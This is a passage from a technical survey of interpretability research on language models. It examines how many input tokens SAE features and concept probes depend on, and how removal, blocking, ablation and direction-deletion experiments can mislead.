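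PCA won clearly on an *induction* task, in which the model sees five random words, then the first one again, and should predict the second. GPT-2 small did this correctly 75% of the time. The shared concept was the identity of the first word, with scope {1, 6}. Identifying one of the 50 possible words takes log₂50, or 5.6 bits, and each method had four yes-or-no features. The autoencoder's top features each picked out a single word, such as "gym" or "pen". A feature that is on for one word in 50 provides at most 0.14 bits, so four provide less than 0.6. The PCA features were each on for about 20% of the words, which allows up to 0.72 bits each, or 2.9 in total. PCA's lead shrank when the researcher used only eight words. The autoencoder might have caught up with 50 features, but the researcher argues that splitting one concept into 50 features with the same scope is a fault.

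On three other datasets, no method differed from separate filing by more than about 0.1 bits. One contained random 12-token passages from the web. These passages surely have topics, but a topic word can appear anywhere, so few concepts are tied to particular positions. Another was made from templates whose blanks were filled independently, so the positions shared no information. The third contained two-digit addition problems, which GPT-2 can't solve.

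The researcher trusts the ranking of the methods more than any of the numbers. The procedure involved about a dozen choices, and the researcher used mutual information mainly because it had worked on the simplest example. Turning features into yes-or-no concepts discards most of their information. The number of possible scopes doubles with every additional token, so the procedure may not work on longer texts. The experiment also didn't test Eisenstat's agreement theorem. To test it, the researcher suggests training two autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether they find the same concepts with the same scopes.

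### What a concept is about and what a model uses

Causal attribution can assign a different scope to the same feature than mutual information does, because it measures which predictions the model uses the feature for, not which tokens the feature is about in the data. Suppose an experimenter deletes the topic from the activations of the model trained on three-word texts and checks which next-word predictions get worse. The predictions for words 2 and 3 get worse, because the model was using the topic to rule out half of the vocabulary. The prediction for word 1 doesn't change, because the model makes it before it has read anything. By this test the topic has scope {2, 3}, which is the inefficient arrangement in the last column of the table.

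Removal experiments test the opposite causal direction, from the input tokens to the representation, so their results can differ from both. If a model reads the topic from word 1 and ignores the other two, a probe would still recover the topic every time, and mutual information would still give the scope {1, 2, 3}, because all three words correlate with the topic. But removing word 1 would eliminate the representation, while removing either of the others would have no effect. Mutual information would therefore overcount the words the model relies on. With secret sharing it would undercount, since each share on its own has no mutual information with the secret. The scope would be empty even if the model had learned to decode the secret from any two shares.

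The researcher also considered cutting texts off at every possible length to see where each feature first appears, but didn't try it because of the cost. This would show how early in a text a feature has enough support. Testing whether the later words are enough on their own would require removing the beginning of the text instead.

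## How many tokens do features and concept probes turn out to need?

Several experiments show how much text a feature or probe needs, although none of them set out to measure input redundancy and none reports M, K or D. They still limit what those counts can be, because a feature that is active on a lone token reacts to removal very differently from one that needs a whole phrase. Four of these studies examined SAE features:

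| Study | Models and layers | Features | What the experimenters did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* | mainly Gemma 3 12B and 4B (layers 17, 22, 27) and an 8B DeepSeek model (layer 19) | up to 100 per configuration | inserted activating tokens into unrelated text |
| *From Input to Output* | Gemma 2 2B (layers 0, 6, 12, 18, 24) | 100 | ran every vocabulary token in a very short text |
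| *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* | six models, all layers | 3.9 million | checked whether each feature's highest activations fell on one word |
| *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* | Gemma 2 2B (layer 12) | 2,061 | generated new texts like the ones that activate each feature |

### Inserting tokens into unrelated text

Researchers often choose candidate "reasoning features" by finding SAE features that are much more active on worked solutions than on ordinary web text. But worked solutions also contain more phrases like "Okay, so I need to", and a feature might respond only to those.

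*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tested this by finding the tokens on which each candidate was most active and inserting a few of them into passages of web text. The researchers tried eight methods. Some added three tokens at the start of the passage or scattered them through it, and others inserted short phrases. For each method, they compared 500 passages with insertions to 500 without, and calculated an effect size called Cohen's d:

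d = (mean activation with insertion − mean activation without) / pooled standard deviation

They classified each feature by its largest d across the eight methods:

| Largest d | Classification |
| --- | --- |
| 0.8 or more | token-driven |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | partially token-driven |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | weakly token-driven |
| below 0.2 | context-dependent |

The first three classes also require statistical significance, but with 500 passages in each group, any d of 0.2 or more is automatically significant.

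The current version of the paper covers 22 configurations, each a combination of model, layer, reasoning dataset and ranking method. It reports that 45% to 90% of candidate features fall into the first three classes, but this range describes only the 14 main configurations. The share fell to 43% on older Gemma 2 models and reached 95% and 96% with two other ranking methods.

The largest d averaged between 0.521 and 1.471 in each of the main configurations, and 0.974 overall. If activations were normally distributed with equal spread, a d of 0.974 would mean that a random passage with insertions had a higher activation than a random passage without them about 75% of the time. A d of 0.2 would make that 56%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Real activations are much more skewed, so these percentages are only a rough guide, but the "weakly token-driven" class clearly includes features that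 insertion hardly affects.

A large d also doesn't show that insertion activates a feature as strongly as a real solution does. For Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, the mean activation was 417 on web text, 550 after insertion and 558 on worked solutions. The paper describes the last two as equal, but the medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by that measure insertion closed about a third of the gap between web text and worked solutions.

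The first version of the paper, from January 2026, reported that 59% to 94% of candidates responded. A change in how the researchers sampled texts may explain most of the difference. The first version describes the passages in the insertion test as truncated to 64 tokens, and the current one as divided into 64-token chunks. Many of the first version's examples of reasoning text are the openings of solutions, which are full of stock phrases. One feature was active on "Okay," at the start of a text, whether the text was a physics solution or a complaint about a coffee machine. The current version's examples mostly come from the middle of solutions.

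This explanation doesn't fit all the results. The average effect fell in eight of the 12 Gemma 3 configurations but rose in the other four. Neither DeepSeek average changed between versions, so the researchers probably reran only the Gemma 3 experiments.

Insertion tests whether a few tokens are sufficient. In one configuration, placing three tokens at the start of the passage had the largest effect for about 70% of features. This placement is a fairly strict test because, in a left-to-right model, the passage that follows can't change the activations at those three positions. If the highest activation was at one of them, it depended on at most three tokens.

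However, the researchers didn't test whether one of the three would have been enough. They also recorded the highest activation anywhere in the passage, so a feature could pass just by being active on an inserted token. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that information from the token would reach a later readout position.

The results also don't show how many activating tokens a real solution contains. One solution might contain a single "Okay," and another might contain six different phrases that each activate the feature. Insertion gives the same result in both cases, but removing "Okay," from the first solution would deactivate the feature, while removing any one phrase from the second would leave it active. Measuring redundancy would require removing tokens from the solutions.

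A feature classified as "context-dependent" may still depend only on which words are present. For example, a feature might be active whenever a text contains any five of 20 planning words. Inserting three of them would not activate it, so the rule would classify it as context-dependent. But a text with 12 of these words would be highly redundant, with K = 2 and D = 8 by the formula for "any m of n".

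The researchers tested context-dependent features by having a language model write counterexamples. One feature in Gemma 3 4B seemed to respond to a cluster of words such as "I", "first", "effectively" and "comprehensively". It was active on a sentence about stocking a break room with coffee, but stayed below 5% of its maximum on a solution to a subtraction problem that had been reworded to keep the arithmetic and leave out the cluster. None of the features tested this way met the paper's criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

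Rewording a solution is like removing a group of words, because it removes all the suspected cues at once. For this feature, it showed that the arithmetic was not enough without them, but not whether the feature would have survived removing only "effectively".

### Scanning the vocabulary

The agent in *From Input to Output* is a language model that chooses its own experiments to interpret SAE features. One of its tools runs Gemma 2 2B on each of the 255,994 ordinary tokens in the vocabulary separately, with only a start marker before it. This amounts to a keep-only test of every token. A feature that is inactive on all of these tokens needs at least two tokens to activate, and any other feature needs only one.

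The feature mentioned earlier that needed "Despite" in the context was feature 3450 at layer 18. When the agent placed "Despite" before each of 50,000 randomly sampled tokens, four activated the feature. Across the whole vocabulary, 39 tokens did, including "soundness", "flawless", "manageable" and "reassurance". For the two-word text "Despite soundness", M is 0, and K and D are both 1.

The 39 tokens are interchangeable across different texts, but one of them is redundant within a text only if the text also contains another, and each is in a position where it can activate the feature.

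Another feature at layer 18 was active on 22 tokens shown on their own. "InThe" activated it most strongly, and others included the Italian words "nei" and "nella", which both mean "in the". In the agent's 45 activating examples from Neuronpedia, a public database of features, the feature was mostly active on "the", but "the" did not activate it alone. The feature seems to respond to "in the" in several languages. If so, the number of tokens it needs depends on how the language and tokenizer divide the phrase, with two needed for "in the" but one for "nella".

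A layer 6 feature depended less on context. In an earlier test, the researchers placed each vocabulary token in six short templates. In every template, the programming keyword "endforeach" was one of the two tokens that activated the feature most strongly. The surrounding words weren't necessary for the activation, but they changed its strength, which ranged from 23.4 to 32.5.

The agent requested further scans for only five of the 100 features. But it stops once its description of a feature passes a set of tests, so some of the other 95 may also need more than one token. In one test, a language model writes sentences that match the description, and the agent checks whether they activate the feature. Before any refinement, the sentences activated the feature 68% of the time when the description came from the single-token scan, and 84% when it came from Neuronpedia's longer examples. This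 suggests that single tokens missed some of the conditions that activate these features. After refinement, the gap was smaller, at 85% and 92%.

### Features tied to a single word

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* looked for features whose highest activations almost all fall on one word. A single-token feature had to meet three criteria:

1. The highest activation, v_1, must exceed the second highest, v_2, by enough that (v_1 − v_2)/v_1 is at least 0.3.
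2. The same word, ignoring capitals, must account for at least 12 of the 20 highest activations.
3. The top token must be a complete word.

In GPT-2 small, 364 features across all 12 layers qualified, which is about 0.12% of the total. The paper reports 1.48%, which is 364 divided by the 24,576 features of one layer.

Dropping the requirement for a complete word raises the number of qualifying features to 4,227, many of which presumably respond to fragments of words. The first criterion may also exclude some obvious cases, because a feature that was equally active every time its word appeared would have almost no difference between v_1 and v_2.

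The count also varied with the detection method. The criteria found almost no single-token features in the SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, apparently because a conversion step had changed the distribution of activations. A second method compared each feature's direction with the model's vector for each token, without using activations. It found 2,872 single-token features, all of which were active on their predicted token at least once in 4,096 texts. That is a weak test, since a feature could pass it while being inactive on most occurrences of the token.

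About 91% of the GPT-2 small features were in layer 0, which the paper describes as encoding token identity before attention moves information between positions. At that stage, only the token at the readout position can support a feature. In later layers, a feature may be active on a single word and still need others, so where it is active doesn't tell us which earlier words it needed. For example, the "in the" feature was active mostly on "the", but "the" alone did not activate it.

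The number of supporting tokens also depends on the readout. Suppose the word "nebula" appears three times, and an early-layer feature is active on each occurrence. The feature's activation at the first "nebula" depends on that occurrence alone. If the score is instead the feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, any one of the three occurrences is enough, so M, K and D are all 3.

The paper also reports experiments that deleted SAE features from the model's activations and left the input text unchanged. So when it calls some features "locally redundant", the term refers to storage redundancy.

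### Features that stay inactive on similar text

A feature's name, such as "cooking", suggests which words an experimenter should remove, but some of those words may not affect the feature's activation. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* reports how common this is. The researchers gave a language model 15 short extracts that activated a feature and had it write 10 similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the proportion of the new texts that activate it.

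Of 1,347 features that an automated test rated as highly interpretable, only 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and only 23 on at most a fifth. Human judges checked 62 new texts that had failed to activate their features, without knowing which kind of text they were rating. They found 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the activating extracts, compared with 83% for extracts that had activated the feature. So poorly written texts don't explain most of the failures.

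Low sensitivity can therefore make a text look more redundant than it is. Suppose a text contains four words related to cooking, but the cooking feature responds to only two of them. An experimenter who counts the related words would expect D to be about 4, when it could be 2 or less. Running a keep-only test on each word would reveal the error.

The study also includes something close to a removal experiment. Before measuring sensitivity, the researchers cut each activating text from 128 tokens to the activating token and the 10 tokens on each side. They kept only features that were still active on at least 90% of their shortened texts. The 10 later tokens can't affect the activation, so the features that passed usually needed at most 11 tokens.

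Many features failed this test. In the widest SAE, which has about a million features, 79% of the sampled features were excluded, compared with 51% in an SAE with 65,000 features. These figures include features too rare to provide 15 examples, so the proportion that failed because of shortening is lower. Some of those might need words from further back, while others might be disrupted by text that begins mid-sentence. The remaining features are probably simpler than average, as the paper acknowledges, which may make the sensitivity results look better than they would for all features.

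### Keeping only the end or the beginning

Another way to measure how much context a representation needs is to keep only the last n tokens and gradually increase n. *Tokenized SAEs* made this kind of comparison on GPT-2 small, but it used cosine similarity, which can stay high even when a particular representation disappears. A probe score would be a better measure here.

The shortest ending of the text whose probe score passes the threshold is a sufficient subset, but a smaller one may exist. As with pruning, finding this subset doesn't show whether the rest of the text would also be enough on its own.

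Abdelwahab and colleagues instead measure probe scores word by word as a text grows from its beginning. Later words can't change an earlier activation, so one run on the full text gives the score for every possible beginning and takes much less compute than removing tokens.

The order of the words determines which of them seem important, however. Suppose the astronomy probe's threshold is 2.0 and its score develops like this:

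| Last word read | Score |
| --- | --- |
| The | 0.2 |
| astronomer | 3.1 |
| telescope | 3.6 |
| galaxy | 3.8 |
| nebula | 3.9 |
| supernova | 4.0 |

"Astronomer" raises the score by 2.9, and the other four topic words add only 0.9 between them. But removing "astronomer" from the full sentence might lower the final score only from 4.0 to 3.8, because the later words could replace it, so the large increase doesn't show that the representation depends on that word. Each later word may look unimportant only because the score was already high before it appeared.

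The readout position also moves in a growing context, so a rise at "nebula" may partly reflect the word's own vector, which contributes directly to the activation there. In a removal experiment, the score always comes from the same token, so this doesn't affect the comparison.

Growing the context can also show that later words weaken a representation. The ambition probe's output fell when the story moved on, even though the words that had raised it were still in the text. This is a reason to test the condition behind K ≤ D, although it doesn't strictly contradict that condition, which applies to a fixed readout position.

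Foote and colleagues' *N2G*, an early example of removal applied to single neurons, pruned the text around an activation and masked individual tokens. This comes closest to measuring which input tokens an internal activation depends on, but pruning first can hide redundancy. Suppose that either "chef" or "onions" alone could keep a neuron above half its original activation. Pruning might discard "chef" and keep "onions". Masking "onions" in the shortened text would then deactivate the neuron and make the word look indispensable, even though "chef" could substitute for it in the full text. The experimenter can detect this by also masking "onions" in the full text.

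## Does survival mean that the representation is distributed?

If a representation survives the loss of a token, it is tempting to call it distributed. That word has at least three meanings in research on language models:

- Many tokens in the text provide evidence for the representation.
- The model stores the information at many token positions.
- The model spreads the information over many directions in its activations, or over many components, such as attention heads and layers.

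Removing tokens directly tests only the evidence in the text. If "galaxies" is the only astronomy word in a text, the model may copy the topic to many later positions. But if an experimenter removes the word, the model never makes those copies, so they can't preserve the representation. The table shows how the number of supporting tokens and the number of storage places can combine.

| | One storage place | Many storage places |
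| --- | --- | --- |
| One supporting token | a line break that a single unit detects | "galaxies" at the start of a text, with copies of the topic at every later word |
| Many supporting tokens | five astronomy words that all contribute to one direction at the full stop | five astronomy words, with copies of the topic at several positions and in several directions |

If removing tokens one at a time has no effect but removing several together eliminates the representation, the text belongs in the bottom row. The results don't show which column it belongs in.

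### Storage at several positions

A position doesn't necessarily keep a record of its own token. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* used linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify a token and its neighbours from the representation at that token's position. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes quickly lost the ability to identify that token and the ones before it in the early layers. The same happened at the ends of words that the tokenizer splits, but not at other tokens.

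The researchers think that the model overwrites the pieces of a name as it forms a representation of the whole. If so, a probe for the token "Star" could fail at "Wars" even though the model needed "Star" to recognise the film. The evidence is indirect because the researchers trained the probes on ordinary text, so the probes might miss information that the model encodes differently at the ends of names. The researchers also used the pattern to search for words and names. On Wikipedia text, about 45% of the sequences they found with Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or names, compared with 5% for Llama-3-8b.

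Researchers sometimes compare probes trained on different token positions to find out how widely a model stores a concept. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) did this in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, using prompts that forbid a concept, such as "Do not mention white bear." They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B using the last token's vector, the average over all tokens, or only the tokens associated with the concept. The table gives each probe's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random text with the concept above one without it. It also gives the largest increase in probe score from a prompt that didn't mention the concept to one that forbade it.

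| Positions used | AUC | Largest increase in score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concept tokens | 0.880 | 0.81 |
| All tokens, averaged | 0.919 | 0.63 |
| Last token | 0.860 | 0.28 |

Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude from the high AUC for the average that the model distributes concept information broadly. But the average includes the concept's own tokens. Suppose these are one token in ten, and each has a value of 10 along the probe's direction while the other tokens have 0. The average is then 1 with the concept and 0 without it, and a probe can easily tell these values apart if there is little noise. Averaging over every token except the concept's own would be a better test.

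The last token provides better evidence of storage elsewhere, because the example prompts end with a full stop and the probe still has an AUC of 0.860 there. But the increase in score is much smaller at the last token than at the concept's own tokens, which suggests that most of the signal stays near the words that introduced it. (The three increases come from different probes and layers, so this comparison is only approximate.)

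The experiment also shows that the name was not the only possible evidence for the concept in the input. Some prompts forbade a description of the concept, such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", without naming it. In the layer with the largest increase, the average-based probe gave these prompts a mean score of 0.66, compared with 0.79 for prompts with the name and 0.16 for prompts with neither the name nor a description.

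### A few tokens with very high scores

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) found in *The SuperActivator Mechanism* that reliable information about a concept is concentrated in a few tokens. They scored each token by the dot product of its vector with the concept's direction. In passages that expressed the concept, many tokens scored no higher than tokens in unrelated passages, but a small number, which they call SuperActivators, scored far above the rest.

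They then compared several ways of deciding whether a text contained a concept. These are the F1 scores for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct on three text datasets, where 1 means no missed concepts and no false alarms:

| Dataset | Last token | Average of all tokens | SuperActivators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PERSUADE | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

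Detection got worse when they included tokens below the top 5 to 10% of scores for the concept.

Their explanation involves attention heads that both look for a concept and write it back. If token i has a score of s_i, such a head changes it to

s_i + λ Σ_j α_ij s_j

where λ is the strength of the writing, and the attention weight α_ij is proportional to exp(γ s_i s_j), with γ the strength of the looking. A token with a high score therefore attends more to other high-scoring tokens and receives a larger boost. For example, take six tokens with scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, and set λ to 1 and γ to 0.5. After one pass, the three different scores become 0.50, 1.85 and 3.24. The gap between the top two tokens grows from 1 to 1.39, while the gap below them grows from 1 to 1.35. Repeating this over several layers pulls the highest scores away from the rest. Eventually attention concentrates on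 the top token, and relative differences among high scores fade.

A high score in a deep layer therefore doesn't identify a supporting word, because part of the score may come from other tokens. The results also show a weakness of reading at the last token, where a probe may miss a concept that is obvious at another position. An experimenter could instead find the highest-scoring position in the full text and read there in every later run.

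### Sentiment at commas and full stops

Models can also store information at tokens that provide no evidence for it. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 small completes short film reviews that each contain an adjective and a verb expressing the same opinion, followed by "This movie is". They found nine attention heads that are mainly responsible for these completions. Some copy the sentiment of the adjective and verb to the word "movie" near the end. Others read it from "movie", and directly from the adjective and verb, to predict the next word. Each review thus has two words that express the sentiment, but the model stores it in at least three places.

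They call this the *summarization motif*, and found it at punctuation too. To measure its importance, they *ablated* the sentiment direction, removing that part of the activations while the model was running. On a standard set of film reviews, the model then lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying sentiment. Ablating the direction only at commas accounted for 36 percentage points of this loss.

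Deleting a comma from the text is a different intervention, because the model can then store the summary elsewhere. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) still found, in *LLM-Microscope*, that removing commas, articles and other common words lowered performance on a test of general knowledge and a test of long-text comprehension, even when they removed only irrelevant tokens. A drop after removing a comma might therefore occur because the model lost a place to store information rather than because it lost evidence.

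Later tests suggest that the role of punctuation varies between models. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, trained GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma models to answer simple logic questions. At each layer, they zeroed the activations at full stops and question marks, and in a separate test kept only those activations. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24, and none of Gemma's.

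In GPT-2's last five layers, the question mark alone was necessary and sufficient. This is less striking than it looks, because the paper's example prompt ends with a question mark and left-to-right models normally produce their answer from the last position, so most of the relevant information has to be there by then. Full stops provide better evidence that punctuation holds summaries. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the activation at the first full stop with one from another prompt and asked about that prompt's content. In DeepSeek, the rate of answers that matched the other prompt rose from about 20% to 60% at layer 4, then fell back to 20%. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4, while the replacement had little effect in Gemma.

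At layer 4 of GPT-2, accuracy was high when only the question mark's activation remained, but it fell as the researchers restored more of the other words' activations while keeping those of the full stops at zero. The condition behind K ≤ D can therefore fail for stored activations as well as for tokens. Setting activations to zero is a drastic change, though, and may cause some of this behaviour.

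A probe can also find a copy that the model doesn't use. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studies how models keep track of objects in boxes. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe could read from a box's token that something had been removed from the box. But cancelling this information at that token didn't have the expected effect on the answer, and the results suggest that the model used a copy at the object's token instead.

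### Storage in several directions

When researchers want to know whether a model uses the information that a probe reads, they often delete the probe's direction and check whether the model's performance drops. If ŵ is the direction, scaled to length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that deleting a probe's direction usually leaves the information in place. Suppose a model stores the value y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Deleting the probe's direction gives (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second number. The model's performance collapses if later layers use the first number and stays the same if they use the second. Since y is still available in both cases, the experiment doesn't test whether the model needs it.

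Jiang tested this on small models trained to track a running state, such as whether a string of 0s and 1s has contained an odd number of 1s so far (its *parity*). After deleting the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on what remained. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

To remove the information more thoroughly, Jiang repeatedly trained a probe and deleted its direction until no linear probe did better than chance. This method, *iterative nullspace projection*, comes from earlier work. Since deleting many directions can damage a model regardless of what they contain, Jiang also deleted the same number of random directions as a control.

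On parity and a task about combining permutations, deleting one direction had removed at most 4.9% of above-chance accuracy. Deleting the whole set removed 78 to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting random directions removed at most 3.9%. So the models did depend on the information, although deleting single directions had not shown this. The sets were capped at 100 of the 128 directions and averaged 66 to 100. In many cases, a new probe still did better than chance after 100 directions had been deleted.

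Parity is also an example of storage redundancy without input redundancy. Removing any 1 from the string changes whether the number of 1s is odd, so no other token can make up for its loss. Yet the model stores the result in more than one direction.

The deletion method has limits. In one run, Jiang deleted 23 directions. No linear probe could then read the parity, but the model still solved the task perfectly well. It may have used information in a form that linear probes can't read. In two larger pretrained models, deleting 256 of 768 directions reduced parity performance by 71% and 89%. But the procedure rarely removed everything, since new probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases.

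A token-removal experiment with one fixed probe can have the same problem. Suppose "telescope" affects one direction and "nebula" another, and the probe reads only the first. Removing "telescope" lowers the score, although the topic is still readable from "nebula". An experimenter can check for this by removing the same kind of word from many texts and training a new probe on the resulting representations. Real concepts may well need more than one direction. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a single direction may not fully capture sentiment, because the representation of sentiment can vary with how the language is used.

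### Copies or a distributed code?

Removing single units inside the model can be as misleading as removing single tokens. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, studied a language model with 125 million parameters in which some MLP units have a readable form, either A × B ("A and B") or A × (1 − B) ("A and not B"), where A and B are values between 0 and 1. One of these units distinguished common function words, such as "the", from content words, but switching it off changed the loss by less than 0.001 nats.

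But many units carried the same feature. When Oskin deleted the feature's direction from the layer's output, which affects all of them at once, the loss rose 148 times as much as when he deleted a random direction. The same pattern appeared across layers: switching off the readable units in every layer at once raised the loss by 5.16 nats, while the increases from switching them off one layer at a time added up to about 3.5 nats. Much of this effect isn't specific to readable units, however, since switching off an equal number of ordinary units raised the loss by 4.63 nats.

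Oskin recommends deleting directions instead of units, but Jiang's results limit what such a deletion can establish. A large loss shows that the model relies on the deleted direction, though other directions may still contain the information.

If no single unit matters but a group does, the model might contain many copies of the same unit or spread each concept over units that are all different. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) distinguishes these cases with a *low-rank test* on the "A and B" units in a later version of the model. Switching off any one of these units typically barely changed the loss, while switching off all of them raised it by 0.65 nats.

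Suppose that 180 units are exact copies, so that on token t they all have the activation a_t. If unit u writes in the direction w_u, their total output is

a_t w_1 + a_t w_2 + … + a_t w_180 = a_t (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_180)

This is a single direction multiplied by one number per token, so its *rank* is 1. To run the test, Oskin removes the units' combined output from one layer and adds back an approximation of rank r, starting with a small r and increasing it until the loss recovers. If the layer contains a few units copied many times, a small r is enough.

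At the first layer, rank 4 restored 95% of the effect, with about 180 units for each distinct operation. At layers 9 and 10, the same recovery took a rank of about 256. A high rank doesn't prove that the model distributes its concepts, because 256 units that each detect something different would also need a rank of 256. But Oskin found that no single unit reproduced the important patterns in these layers, with best correlations of 0.4 to 0.7, compared with more than 0.9 at the first layer.

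Simple token features were an exception. Even at layer 10, one unit could detect a line break with an AUC of 1.00. For capitalised words, the best unit reached 0.75 and the whole group 0.82. So the same layer can store one kind of information in a single unit and another across many.

In each layer, a single pattern accounted for 74 to 90% of the variance in the activations, but restoring it at layer 10 recovered only 3.7% of the loss. Cosine similarity could therefore stay high even if the rest of the activations were lost. These results come from one training run of an unusual model, and we don't know whether ordinary models have the same structure.

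### Layers that compensate for each other

Removing a component may have little effect because other components make up for it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one attention layer, a later one often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and might be expected to encourage backups. They also found that late MLP layers usually lower the score of the most likely next token.

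A model can appear to compensate for a removed component even when no backup takes over. Suppose that the predicted token has a score of 3 from other sources, an attention layer adds 3, and a late layer then subtracts a third of the total. The final score is 4. Without the attention layer, it is 3 − 1 = 2. Removing a contribution of 3 lowers the score by only 2 because the late layer, following the same rule in both runs, subtracts 1 instead of 2.

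*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this kind of fixed opposition explains much of what researchers have called self-repair. In a well-studied task where GPT-2 small must choose the right name, seven attention heads fitted the paper's account, all of which already worked against the answer in the intact model. The paper's summary of earlier work reports that *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) attributes part of the effect to normalisation, which rescales the residual stream, and part to a small number of neurons.

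There is also evidence of backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for eight known backup heads among GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone identified the backups only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.60. Ranking them by how much more important they became once the three main heads were removed raised the AUC to 0.94. A backup matters more when the components it backs up are gone, which is also why "onions" mattered more after the other three nouns had been removed from the cooking sentence.

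Both processes can occur in one model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten information-retrieving heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. Backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copied words had less and less effect. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backup heads did not increase the backup heads' contribution, so losing that direct input isn't enough to explain the response. Researchers still find that models compensate for missing components, but they disagree about how much of this is a response to damage.

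Removing a token leaves every component intact, so survival isn't evidence of the Hydra effect. The remaining tokens may still activate different heads than before, and the final score can't show this. If an experimenter ablates an activation instead, later layers may compensate for the damage, so it helps to measure the score both just after the ablation and at the usual readout layer.

### Combining removal, blocking and ablation

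None of these studies tests input evidence and storage together for the same token, but an experimenter could do so with three interventions:

1. Remove the token from the text.
2. Leave it in the text, but block all later positions from attending to it from layer ℓ on.
3. Leave the text and attention alone, but replace the activation at the token's position at layer ℓ with an average activation from unrelated texts.

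Every intervention uses the same measurement at the same readout position, which must come after the token and at a layer above ℓ. Blocking from the first layer is equivalent to removing the token, while blocking from a later layer lets the token's information spread first. Replacing the whole activation avoids the problem Jiang found with deleting a single direction.

The possible results are:

| Removal | Blocking from layer ℓ | Ablation at layer ℓ | Likely explanation |
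| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fails | fails | fails | The token is necessary, and the model still needs information from its position at layer ℓ. |
| fails | survives | survives | The token is necessary, but enough of its information has already reached other positions. |
| survives | fails | fails | Other tokens can replace this one, but in the original run the model relied on information stored at its position. |
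| survives | survives | survives | Neither the token nor its position is necessary. |
| either | survives | fails | The replacement activation probably misled later layers. |
| either | fails | survives | The position may have recovered information from earlier tokens, or blocking may have disrupted attention. |

The sentiment results suggest that some commas would fit the third row. A comma contributes no evidence, so the representation could survive its removal. But if the model had gathered the sentiment at the comma's position by layer ℓ, blocking or ablating that position would cause a failure.

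Repeating the blocking test with different values of ℓ shows when the information leaves a position. Consider this sentence, with an astronomy probe at the full stop of layer 13 and a threshold of 2.0:

> Galaxies fascinated the student, who read until midnight.

Suppose the full text scores 4.0, and blocking attention to "Galaxies" has these effects:

| Blocked from | Score |
| --- | --- |
| layer 1 | 0.4 |
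| layer 5 | 1.3 |
| layer 9 | 3.8 |

The word is necessary, but by layer 9 enough of its information has moved elsewhere. That information might be at the comma, at several words, or already at the full stop. To find out, the experimenter can ablate the other later positions at layer 9, first one at a time and then together. If the representation survives each single ablation but not the joint one, the model has stored the information redundantly across those positions. If it also survives the joint ablation, the full stop probably already contains enough. The counts K and D also apply here, with positions in place of tokens.

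Testing whether the representation is stored in several directions requires a further step. At the relevant position, the experimenter can delete one probe's direction, train a new probe, and repeat, as Jiang did, with random directions as a control. For this sentence, the experimenter might find dozens of directions at the full stop, even though the text contains only one word about astronomy.

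## When does a removal experiment mislead?

In a removal experiment, researchers interpret a drop in the score as a sign of lost evidence, and a surviving representation as a sign that other tokens supply the same evidence. Both interpretations can be wrong. Removing a word can damage a text in ways unrelated to the word's meaning, and a representation can survive because the model uses its own knowledge to fill in what was removed. The probe may also respond to something other than the concept it is named for, in which case the experiment doesn't measure support for that concept.

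### Text with holes in it

A sentence with several missing words resembles very little of the ordinary text that language models learn from. Such *out-of-distribution* input can produce unusual activations, so a probe's score may fall even if the missing words were irrelevant. Hase and colleagues raised this problem in 2021 in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, cite that work as a reason not to rely on a single removal method, and measure how much the results change with a second one.

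Their tests keep the 20% of words that an attribution method ranks highest. They either delete the other words or replace them with words from other texts. One illustration uses the review "a gorgeous witty seductive movie", which a sentiment model scores at 0.78, compared with 0.50 for an empty review. The share of the signal that survives is

(s(kept words) − s(empty)) / (s(full text) − s(empty))

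Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives a score of 0.72 when the other tokens are deleted and 0.61 when they are replaced. The surviving share is therefore 0.79 with deletion and 0.39 with replacement.

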